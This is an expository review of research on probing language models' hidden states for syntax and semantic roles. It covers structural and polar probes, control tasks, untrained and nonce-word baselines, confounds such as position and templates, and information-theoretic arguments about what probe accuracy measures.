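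Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in the direction from one word's vector to the other's. Their polar probe learns a single matrix B with two objectives. The first is the structural probe's distance loss. The second applies only to linked words. Let s be the vector of the head, the word on which the other depends, minus the vector of the dependent. For every two links s and s′, the probe reduces

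(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²,

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 that they are at right angles. All subject links should therefore point in one direction and all object links in another, at right angles to the first.

To classify a new link, the probe compares the link's direction with the average direction for each type. It picks the type with the largest absolute cosine, and the sign of that cosine shows which word is the head. With a perfect probe, "helped" minus "doctor" would point in the subject direction for "the doctor helped the lawyer" and in the object direction for "the lawyer helped the doctor".

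The two objectives sometimes conflict. In "the clever young doctor", both adjectives should be at distance 1 from "doctor" in the same direction. That would put them at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on the English Web Treebank, a corpus of blogs, emails, reviews and similar text with hand-annotated trees. They used layer 16 of BERT-large and two causal models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how often two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types, with 50% as chance:

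- polar probe: 95%;
- hidden states with no probe: 80%;
- structural probe: 74%;
- polar probe on a model with random weights: 50%.

The 95% is best compared with the 80%. The researchers think the 80% is probably due to words of the same part of speech having similar vectors, so that subtracting a noun's vector from a verb's gives a similar result in many sentences. Part of speech cannot separate subjects from objects, since both are usually nouns attached to verbs. A plot of three link types shows subject and object links pointing in different directions, but the 95% is an average over all link types.

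A stricter measure, the labelled attachment score, counts a link only if its words, type and direction are all correct. The polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B. BERT may have scored highest because it is bidirectional. On Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's, so adding types did not make it better at finding links.

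### From grammatical links to agents and patients

A subject link still doesn't identify the agent of a passive sentence. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) applied the polar probe to relations in meaning instead of grammar. They generated short descriptions of five kinds of structure: the order of unknown numbers, objects on a grid, family trees, metro maps, and people who follow or help each other (e.g. "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher."). In this last kind, distance represents the number of relations between two people, and direction represents the type of relation and who is the agent.

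The researchers listed the relations in random order in each description and chose at random between forms such as "helps" and "is helped by", so neither word order nor grammatical subject could identify the agent. Most of the earlier role probes had weaker controls. The researchers also ended each description with a question that listed the people in a fixed order, and probed the names in that question, so the distance between names in the text could not reveal who was related to whom. In a causal model, this also let every probed state depend on the complete description.

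Each probe was trained on 30 structures and tested on 50 others. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and true values reached about 0.8 for distances and 0.5 to 0.7 for relation types, depending on the domain. The correlation was close to zero in a copy of the model with random weights.

The agent–patient test used only structures that fit on a flat grid, with "follows" along one axis and "helps" along the other. Nobody in these structures can help two people, because both would then be at the same point, like the two adjectives above. Adding two people cut the type score for agent–patient relations by more than half. Unfamiliar names also lowered scores much more than unfamiliar wordings of the relations did. The probe can therefore recover small role structures that fit the grid, but it may not work for ordinary descriptions of events.

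Diego-Simón and colleagues also edited the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered questions about the structures. Adding a relation's direction to the state of the correct answer's token made that answer more likely, and subtracting it made it less likely, mostly in the middle layers. Almost any small edit and its reverse will have opposite effects, so a comparison with random directions of the same size would have strengthened this evidence.

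### Where the predicted trees go wrong

The trees in the 2019 and 2024 studies came mostly from ordinary text, where a probe can get many links right by joining neighbouring words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tested the structural and polar probes on 80,000 generated sentences, using the same three models as the 2024 study.

The probes relied heavily on how close together two words were, but not entirely, since they found links far more accurately than a baseline that used only this distance. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting the subject and verb three words apart cut accuracy on that link by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

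Accuracy also depended on depth in the tree. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent, but accuracy on the innermost pair still fell as the researchers added layers of nesting. Within a sentence, the probes were more accurate on the innermost pair than on the outer ones, which are less deep but further apart, so distance had the larger effect. In ordinary text, the probes did little better than the raw hidden states once the head was ten links deep.

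Long links are also harder for people and ordinary parsers, so a decline with distance does not prove that a probe is following a shortcut. Errors on short sentences are more revealing. In "the mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked "moves" to the adjacent noun, "cat", and produced more wrong trees than right ones. BERT-large had the same problem to a lesser degree. Errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both were plural, and when the verb did not agree with its subject.

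A tree can make this kind of mistake and still get a high UUAS. The sentence has five links, so a tree that attached "moves" to "cat" but got the other four right would score 80%, about as high as BERT did in the original study, even though it makes the cat the one that moves.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Most links in the training corpus join adjacent words, which would teach a probe to place neighbours close together. The models might also represent syntax in a form that no linear transformation can recover, or fail to represent some links at all. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

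The predictability of the words made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes should work on nonsensical sentences, although syntactic probes had generalised poorly to invented words in earlier tests.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, found the same effect of distance in five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Average accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. They also calculated the structural probe's accuracy separately for each type of link. The probe was generally more accurate for objects than for subjects, and least accurate for links between two clauses. The frequency of a link type explained little of this variation. Besides distance, the main factor was the variety of words that could serve as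 the head, and greater variety went with lower accuracy. None of these results held for a version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, that was trained on sentences with shuffled words, so information about which words tend to occur together is not enough to produce them.

### Shifts that the annotated distances do not predict

All the studies above score a probe by its agreement with annotated trees. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, instead kept the annotated distance constant and checked whether the probe's distance changed anyway. They trained structural probes on the English Web Treebank for every layer of 13 causal models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. They then applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions:

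- bare, with the second verb in its plain form: "What did she see him eat?"
- infinitival, with "to" before the second verb: "What did she expect him to eat?"
- finite, meaning that the second verb has a tense: "What did she think he ate?"

"What" is the object of the second verb and would normally follow it, so linguists call its placement at the front wh-movement. In the trees that Chen and Chin intended for all three questions, the pronoun is one link from the second verb and two links from "what". A probe that reproduced those trees perfectly would find no differences between the questions.

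Compared with the bare question, the probes put the pronoun farther from the second verb in the infinitival question and closer to it in the finite one. This held at most layers in all 13 models. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with distances of around 2 to 3 in the bare question. The distance between "what" and the pronoun was greatest in the finite question, again in every model.

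Chen and Chin interpret this through the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's framework for syntax, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its outer edge. Full clauses and certain verb phases are phases. In Chen and Chin's analysis, the embedded part of the bare question contains no phase. In the infinitival question, the edge of a verb phase separates "him" from "eat". The finite question has that edge too, but "he" and "ate" are also together inside a full clause. If words in the same completed phase have more similar vectors, the edge would move the pronoun's and verb's vectors farther apart in the infinitival question, and the shared clause would bring them closer in the finite one.

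This account needs two extra assumptions. The first is that phases affect distances between vectors. Phase theory describes how a grammar builds sentences and implies nothing about those distances. The second is that sharing a clause shortens the distance more than the edge lengthens it. The theory does not determine which effect is stronger, so it could not alone have predicted the shorter distance in the finite question. Chen and Chin present phases as one possible explanation.

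Simpler explanations are possible. The word "to" separates "him" from "eat" in the infinitival question, and probe accuracy is known to fall with distance in the sentence. This could explain the longer probe distance there, but not the shorter one in the finite question. The probe may also be more accurate on "he ate" because it would have constantly seen ordinary subjects followed by past-tense verbs in training, whereas "him eat" is rare. It was far from exact, giving distances of 2 to 3 between a pronoun and verb that should be at distance 1. The finite shift appeared with nearly all of the 20 embedded verbs, so a few common word pairs cannot explain it, but a general preference for tensed verbs after "he" or "she" still could.

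The annotation scheme is another possible cause. The Universal Dependencies guidelines page *xcomp* analyses "We expect them to change their minds" with "them" as the object of "expect", which puts "them" two links from "change" instead of one. If the training corpus follows this guideline, the probe learned to place such pronouns further from the second verb. Chen and Chin checked their questions with an automatic parser, which gave the same distance between pronoun and verb across all three versions in 98.8% of the sets. But the parser uses a somewhat different scheme, and its output does not establish what the probe learned from the corpus.

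A control experiment weakens the phase account further. Chen and Chin used "expect" in both the infinitival and finite questions ("What did she expect he ate?"), so the first verb's meaning could not cause the difference. The infinitival distance was still longer than the finite one in all 13 models, but the word "to" and the annotation scheme would each lead to the same result. The phase account also predicts a finite distance shorter than the bare one, which those two factors do not explain. This difference now appeared in only nine models and was reversed in four.

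Chen and Chin's best evidence comes from replacing a model's internal vector for the first verb in one question with the vector for the first verb in another, for instance replacing "expect" with "think". The input words stayed the same, so "to" could not cause any change.S‌wapping in a finite-type verb should increase the distance between "what" and the pronoun and reduce the distance between the pronoun and the second verb, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes were in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, and in 11 models both distances changed as predicted for at least one of the two swaps. Swapping verbs of the same type had smaller effects with no consistent direction. The edits changed the model's other internal vectors, but Chen and Chin leave open whether those changes affect its output. They also cite a comparison of 32 models in which tree scores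 did not predict accuracy on grammatical minimal pairs.

They argue that opposite changes rule out any explanation in which more structure always means more distance. But ordinary dependency links could also produce opposite changes. Suppose the probe places "what" one link from the first verb, a plausible error because it is biased towards nearby words. Suppose it also treats the pronoun as the object of "expect" but as the subject of the verb after "think". With "expect", the pronoun would be two links from "what" and two from the second verb. With "think", those distances would be three and one. Changing the first verb would then lengthen one distance and shorten the other without any phases. This explanation is untested, but it predicts that the pronoun will be closer to "expect" than to "think", which the same probes could check.

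## Control experiments that separate the probe from the representation

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn a task that the language model never did. Even if a vector only identifies a word and its neighbours, a flexible probe trained on enough parsed sentences can learn much of the grammar itself, and its accuracy will look like evidence that the model encodes grammar. To check for this, researchers change one part of the experiment, such as the labels, the model or the words, and measure how much of the probe's accuracy remains.

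### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built control tasks by replacing the real labels with random ones. Their main test case was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags. They drew one random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be labeled a past-tense verb throughout the corpus. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the real and control tasks had a similar mix of labels.

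They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the random tags. Grammar is no help in predicting these, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. On words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the first contextual layer of ELMo, the figures were:

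- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0;
- probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The flexible probe's 97.3% on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise arbitrary tags this well could also have memorised each word's usual tag. Selectivity measures what the probe can memorise, so it doesn't establish that the probe solved the real task this way.

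For the task of finding the word that each word depends on, Hewitt and Liang built a control by randomly assigning each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words through a single matrix, was 89.0% accurate on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a difference of 6.6 points. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but that figure is for a version trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the probe's inputs.) The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a difference of −0.7 points, so it learned the invented rules slightly better than the grammar.

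A flexible probe can be made more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

A control task differs from shuffling the labels across examples. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a very flexible probe falls to chance on new examples. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses "selectivity" to mean a comparison with shuffled labels. It permutes the psycholinguistic features of 4,000 words and cross-validates the probes over those words. This can show that a score is no better than chance, but it doesn't measure memorisation, because memorising the training words doesn't help with the held-out ones.

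### The control score also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether accuracy on a control task therefore measures the probe alone. If it did, the same probe should memorise random tags about equally well from any set of vectors. They compared GPT-2 Small with a copy whose parameters they had randomised.

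| Probe | GPT-2 | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | pretrained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Linear | random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Multilayer | pretrained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Multilayer | random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | pretrained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Prompting | random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

The multilayer probe's control accuracy fell by 24 points when only the model changed. Control accuracy must therefore depend partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang found a smaller difference between two layers of ELMo. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with the first contextual layer and 65.2% with the second.

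The prompting rows show the method Li and colleagues propose as an alternative to an external probe. They give the model a series of trained vectors, then a sentence, then the word in question, and take the tag from the model's next-token prediction. Prompting is the worst of their three methods by selectivity but the best by its score on the random model, where its 13.14% is barely above the 12.58% for always choosing the most common tag. The linear probe does better than the multilayer one on both controls, so the two rankings differ only in where they place prompting.

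Li and colleagues took the low score on random GPT-2 as a sign that prompting learns little by itself. But the trained vectors act through the model's layers, so they may be powerful in a pretrained model and nearly useless in a random one. If so, the low score is weak evidence about how much prompting can learn in a pretrained model.

Selectivity is still a fair way to compare probes on the same vectors. The gap between 26.0 and 4.5 on ELMo comes from the probes, because nothing else differed. Using selectivity to compare layers or models is riskier. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. That is plausible, but selectivity can also rise because words are harder to identify from the second layer,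 even if that layer encodes parts of speech no better.

High selectivity does not show that a model has used context. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's non-contextual word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, and a linear probe on the output still had a selectivity of 20.6. Words with the same part of speech probably already have similar vectors, so a probe can learn a general rule without memorising each word.

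Researchers still use control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, applies them to probes for parts of speech and dependency relations in two Pythia models. But a control task that assigns random labels to word types can only detect whether a probe memorises word types. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that such tasks do not suit its probes. An information-theoretic objection to control tasks belongs with the formal arguments about probe scores.

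### Untrained encoders and words without context

A year before control tasks were introduced, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) kept the real labels and changed the encoder. It trained recurrent encoders on news text in four ways, including language modelling and autoencoding, and compared them with an encoder that had random weights. It used a probe with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech or its supertag, which is one of 1,327 detailed labels for how a word combines with others. For example, one supertag marks a verb that takes an object to its right and a subject to its left.

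The table gives the best contextual layer and amount of encoder training in each case. The columns marked 1% are for probes trained on about 400 sentences instead of about 40,000.

| Encoder | Part of speech, all data (%) | Part of speech, 1% (%) | Supertag, all data (%) | Supertag, 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
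| Autoencoder | 93.1 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 69.8 |
| Bidirectional language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, the untrained encoder came within 3 points of the language model on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags, and it beat every autoencoder. With 1% of those sentences, it scored below the autoencoders and below a lookup of each word's most common tag. Whether autoencoding appears to teach any syntax therefore depends on how many labelled sentences the probe is trained on.

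Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained encoder did well because random weights still blend neighbouring words into each state. Given enough examples, a probe could identify those neighbours and memorise which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a hidden state. The classifiers were more accurate with the untrained encoder's states than with those of any trained encoder. The language model's states gave better tags than the untrained encoder's while revealing less about nearby words, which is good evidence that they encode something more general than the identities of neighbouring words.

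"Untrained" can mean several things, and each version excludes a different explanation. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, compared three baselines for multilingual BERT. Their probe uses one matrix to predict the type of each word's link to its head and another, much like the structural probe's, to find the head. These are the English results:

| Vectors | Link type correct (%) | Head correct (%) | What a lead over this baseline excludes |
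|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, middle layers | 87.1 | 74.2 | |
| Trained word vectors, no layers | 65.4 | 45.6 | The word alone is enough |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | 66.4 | 41.9 | The word plus an arbitrary mixture of its context is enough |
| Everything random | 58.4 | 37.8 | The network's design and the probe's own training are enough |

A probe can get much of its score on link types without context, because words like "the" are nearly always determiners. Finding the head depends more on the rest of the sentence, and on that task the trained layers score almost 29 points higher than the word vectors.

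One random network might do unusually well or badly, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a model with many. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) If B random networks are probed in the same way, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1).

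With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to part-of-speech probes on BERT, using 500 sentences. Only the middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random layers, so the test measures what training has added. In the same paper, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer.

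### Removing the meaning of the words

If probes do better on trained networks than on untrained ones, training mattered, but training teaches a model about what words mean as well as about grammar. To test how much probes rely on meaning, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained them on ordinary English and tested them on sentences full of invented words, which they called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem. For example, "The doctor helps the lawyers" might become "the plonk sprilts the brulls". Word order, function words, endings such as "-s" and the correct syntax tree all stay the same.

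They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with the structural probe and with what they call the perceptron probe, which learns distances that make the predicted tree match the annotated one. On the invented words, the perceptron probe's UUAS, the percentage of links it recovered, fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline built from non-contextual word vectors and position vectors.

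The structural probe kept less of its lead over a baseline. Maudslay and Cotterell compared its distance correlations with those of a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by simply linking each word to the next.

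These drops may overstate the role of meaning. Invented words are unfamiliar to the models as well as meaningless, and a tokenizer is likely to break them into pieces. Maudslay and Cotterell probed only the first piece of each split word. In GPT-2, the state of that piece cannot depend on the ending that follows it, so the probe may have had no access to the ending that marked a word as a plural noun or a verb. That could be part of why GPT-2 did worst. Maudslay and Cotterell note that the probes may be at fault, and that a fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense.

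Arps and colleagues avoided unfamiliar words by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with other real words. Each replacement had appeared elsewhere in the corpus with the same part of speech, the same link to its head and the same types of dependents. For example, "Your cat will adjust quickly" became "Your health will starve inappropriateliest". They made these test sets in five languages and used probes trained on normal sentences. The scores below are labelled attachment scores, which count a word as correct only if both its head and the link type are right.

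| Language | Multilingual BERT: normal | Drop | mGPT: normal | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

The probes kept between 75% and 96% of their original scores. The causal model, mGPT, lost more in every language, perhaps because it cannot use later words to identify the role of an oddly placed word.

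These smaller drops come from a less demanding test. Arps and colleagues' method found replacements for only 59% of English verbs. It also keeps each word in a kind of position where it has occurred before, so a noun that is usually a subject tends to stay one, which a probe can still exploit. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements by part of speech alone, the English score fell by another 4.6 points and the German score by another 1.2. Some of this further drop probably comes from broken grammar, such as an object after a verb that cannot take one. Even with the more careful method, native speakers judged only 73% to 87% of the sentences grammatical in small samples.

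Together, the two studies make it unlikely that meaning explains most of what syntactic probes detect in BERT-like models. The evidence is weaker for causal models. Neither study changes word order, so a probe that treats the noun before the verb as the subject would pass both tests.

### A probe for causation that detected sentence structure

Some properties under test always occur with a particular construction. In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026) examined whether DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, captures the difference in meaning between sentences such as "The chef melted the butter" and "The chef caused the butter to melt". The longer form suggests that the chef acted indirectly or unusually, and people asked to describe events tend to use it for indirect causes.

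The model's answers gave no sign of it. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and paired sentences like these with statements that the person had acted in a normal or unusual way. In all 188 cases, the model answered that the statement neither followed from the sentence nor conflicted with it.

A logistic regression on the vector of DeBERTa's start token separated the short and long forms with 100% accuracy in layers 4 to 11 and at least 94% in later layers. At first, the model therefore seemed to represent the difference in meaning but fail to use it.

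Butnaru and colleagues then replaced "caused" with "wanted", "watched", "allowed" and "expected", verbs that do not suggest indirect causation. They argued that if the original probes had found something specific to causation, probes should be unable to separate these control sentences from "The chef melted the butter".

| Layer | Short form against "caused" (%) | Short form against control verbs (%) |
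|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| 12 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| 20 | 98.9 | 97.5 |

The probes did nearly as well without indirect causation, the property they were supposed to detect. They could have been detecting the embedded clause, the extra length or just the word "to", since sentences with "caused" and sentences with the control verbs have all three. The vectors might also contain information about indirect causation, but the original 100% accuracy is no evidence that they do.

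The probe's chance-level score of 50% at layer 0 does not rule out such simple cues. Before the first layer, the start token's vector is the same for every sentence, so no probe could have done better, however obvious the difference between the words. A baseline using the average of the word vectors would have been more informative.

The control has weaknesses. Butnaru and colleagues do not report how many examples of each class it contained. If there were four control sentences for every short one, always answering "control" would score 80%, and the score of 87.5% would be less impressive. At layer 4, accuracy for the individual control verbs was only 55.6%, which they take as a hint that early layers may carry some signal specific to causation. "Allowed" is also a doubtful choice, because letting butter melt is arguably an indirect way of causing it to melt. These weaknesses don't explain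 the scores of 97.5% at layers 16 and 20 as easily.

A separate test also gave evidence against DeBERTa encoding the suggestion of an indirect cause. Butnaru and colleagues compared sentences such as "Larry caused the car to stop" with descriptions of a direct cause (pressing the brake) and an indirect one (throwing an obstacle onto the road). In 29 of 30 cases, the sentence's vector was closer to that of the direct description, but the differences were tiny because all the similarities were about 0.999.

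### Position, length, templates and the best layer

A control for word position can follow the same logic as a control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states at different positions for success or failure on a question. Because success rates differ by position, a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position. One control measures how well a probe can exploit position by giving all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative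 one.

The shuffling test would also suit probes for grammatical roles. Suppose that every noun in second position is a subject and every noun in fifth position is an object. Shuffling labels within each position then changes nothing, so selectivity is zero, as it should be, because results from such data could not show that a probe had found roles rather than positions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested a case where position does not determine the label. It shuffled whole sequences of labels between strings of nested brackets, and its control probes stayed at the 24% available from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

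Sentence length can be informative about a sentence's tree. Five words can form only 5³ = 125 different trees if the links have no direction or type, and a few of these are far more common in real sentences than the rest. This is why Maudslay and Cotterell's baseline, the typical tree for each length, was so strong.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Each probe is the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test minus the average for ordinary prompts. Noël wrote six templates (fixed wordings into which the tasks are inserted) for each kind of prompt, built a probe from each of the 36 pairings using the same tasks, and scored the probes on four sizes of one model family. The correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wording.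 On the dataset used to score such probes, a classifier given only which words occurred reached an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could do well there without detecting anything about testing. A classifier given only length reached 0.595.

Noël also examined the practice of reporting only a model's best layer. If each of 20 independent layers had a 5% chance of passing some threshold by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real risk is lower, though not zero. Noël built meaningless probes by randomly flipping which prompt in each pair counted as positive, then selected their best layer in the same way. These probes reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

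Maudslay and Cotterell avoided this problem by choosing the layer on separate data. Arps and colleagues chose mGPT's layer using the normal English test sentences, which may have slightly inflated its score on those sentences and therefore the drop on nonsense.

| Artefact | Control that detects it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised words | Give each word type a random label and retrain the same probe; also test on words absent from training | The probe learns the random labels almost as well, or fails on new words |
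| Word position | Shuffle the real labels among words in the same position | The shuffled labels give nearly the same score |
| Sentence length | Predict from length alone; for trees, use the most typical tree for each length | The baseline comes close to the probe |
| Template | Use matched sentences with the same structure but without the property; also test on templates absent from training | The probe separates the matched sentences too, or fails on new templates |
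| Choice of best layer | Choose the layer on separate data, or let the control use its own best layer | The lead shrinks or disappears |

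## Formal arguments about what a probe score measures

Control tasks are based on the view that the more a probe can memorise, the weaker the evidence its accuracy gives about the language model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected this view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They defined probing as estimating how much information a representation contains about a label. Under that definition, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex, but whether a model encodes syntax becomes a nearly trivial question. Most later formal work uses their mathematics but disputes their definition of probing.

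### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Let T be a label, such as "subject" or "object", and R the vector under study. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the vector, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

With two equally likely labels, H(T) is 1 bit. If the vector settles the label completely, I(T; R) is also 1 bit.

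Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because the true probabilities p(t | r) are unknown. A probe provides approximate probabilities q(t | r), and its expected cross-entropy loss is

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over vectors. It is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

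A probe with a lower loss therefore gives a tighter lower bound, so the argument strictly favours the lowest loss, not the highest accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an equivalent decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, in which the loss equals the label entropy, minus the mutual information, plus the probe's error. A high loss can come from an uninformative vector or a bad probe, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone.

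Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. Such a task gives each word one fixed label, so "love" could be a noun or a verb but never both, and the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes that do badly on control tasks penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. This is a fair objection to choosing probes by selectivity, but the bound doesn't separate the model's contribution from the probe's, which is what Hewitt and Liang wanted to do.

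### The data-processing argument

The second result assumes only that the model computes its vectors from the sentence S by a fixed function f, and that no two sentences produce the same vectors.

1. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on S can add information about T. So I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)).
2. Because every sentence has different vectors, an inverse function f⁻¹ can recover the sentence from them. Applying the inequality again gives I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S).
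3. Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S).

BERT's vectors thus contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The proof does not depend on training, so the same is true of a random network that gives each sentence a different vector. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that it is even true of a function that assigns each sentence a unique integer.

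Pimentel and colleagues supported the uniqueness assumption by arguing informally that, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a corresponding theorem for causal transformers. For two different prompts, they consider the squared distance between the last token's states as a function of the model's parameters. If the model's components are smooth, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one parameter setting gives the prompts different states, so random initialisation almost surely does too. They also prove that the states remain almost surely different after any finite number of ordinary gradient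 steps. Exceptions require something like two words with identical embeddings, or rounding of the network's values. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models.

The theorem concerns the last token. Uniqueness fails for earlier tokens in a causal model, whose states are the same however the sentence continues. It also fails for sums of word vectors, which ignore word order, and for an autoencoder whose latent variables have collapsed. Representations like these may not contain word roles at all.

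Information can be hard to extract even when it is certainly present. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt exactly from one layer's states at every position. At each position, they try vocabulary items one at a time until one produces the matching state. They have no efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last state alone, although their theorem guarantees that this state identifies the prompt.

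The same difficulty affected the experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, which compared multilingual BERT in 11 languages with fastText, which gives each word a vector that ignores context. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. English dependency labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.45 bits of uncertainty and fastText's left 1.00, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the entropy, the largest gain in any of the languages. On parts of speech, BERT scored below fastText in six languages. This could not happen with perfect probes, because a BERT vector identifies the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The negative results must therefore come from imperfect estimates, probably because the probes had too little data to extract what BERT's vectors contained.

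### Information that a limited probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and called for a formal definition of ease. Hewitt and colleagues went further and concluded that mutual information is the wrong target for probing. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly argues that hidden states cannot contain anything new about the input, so the question is how a model organises and uses the information already in the input.

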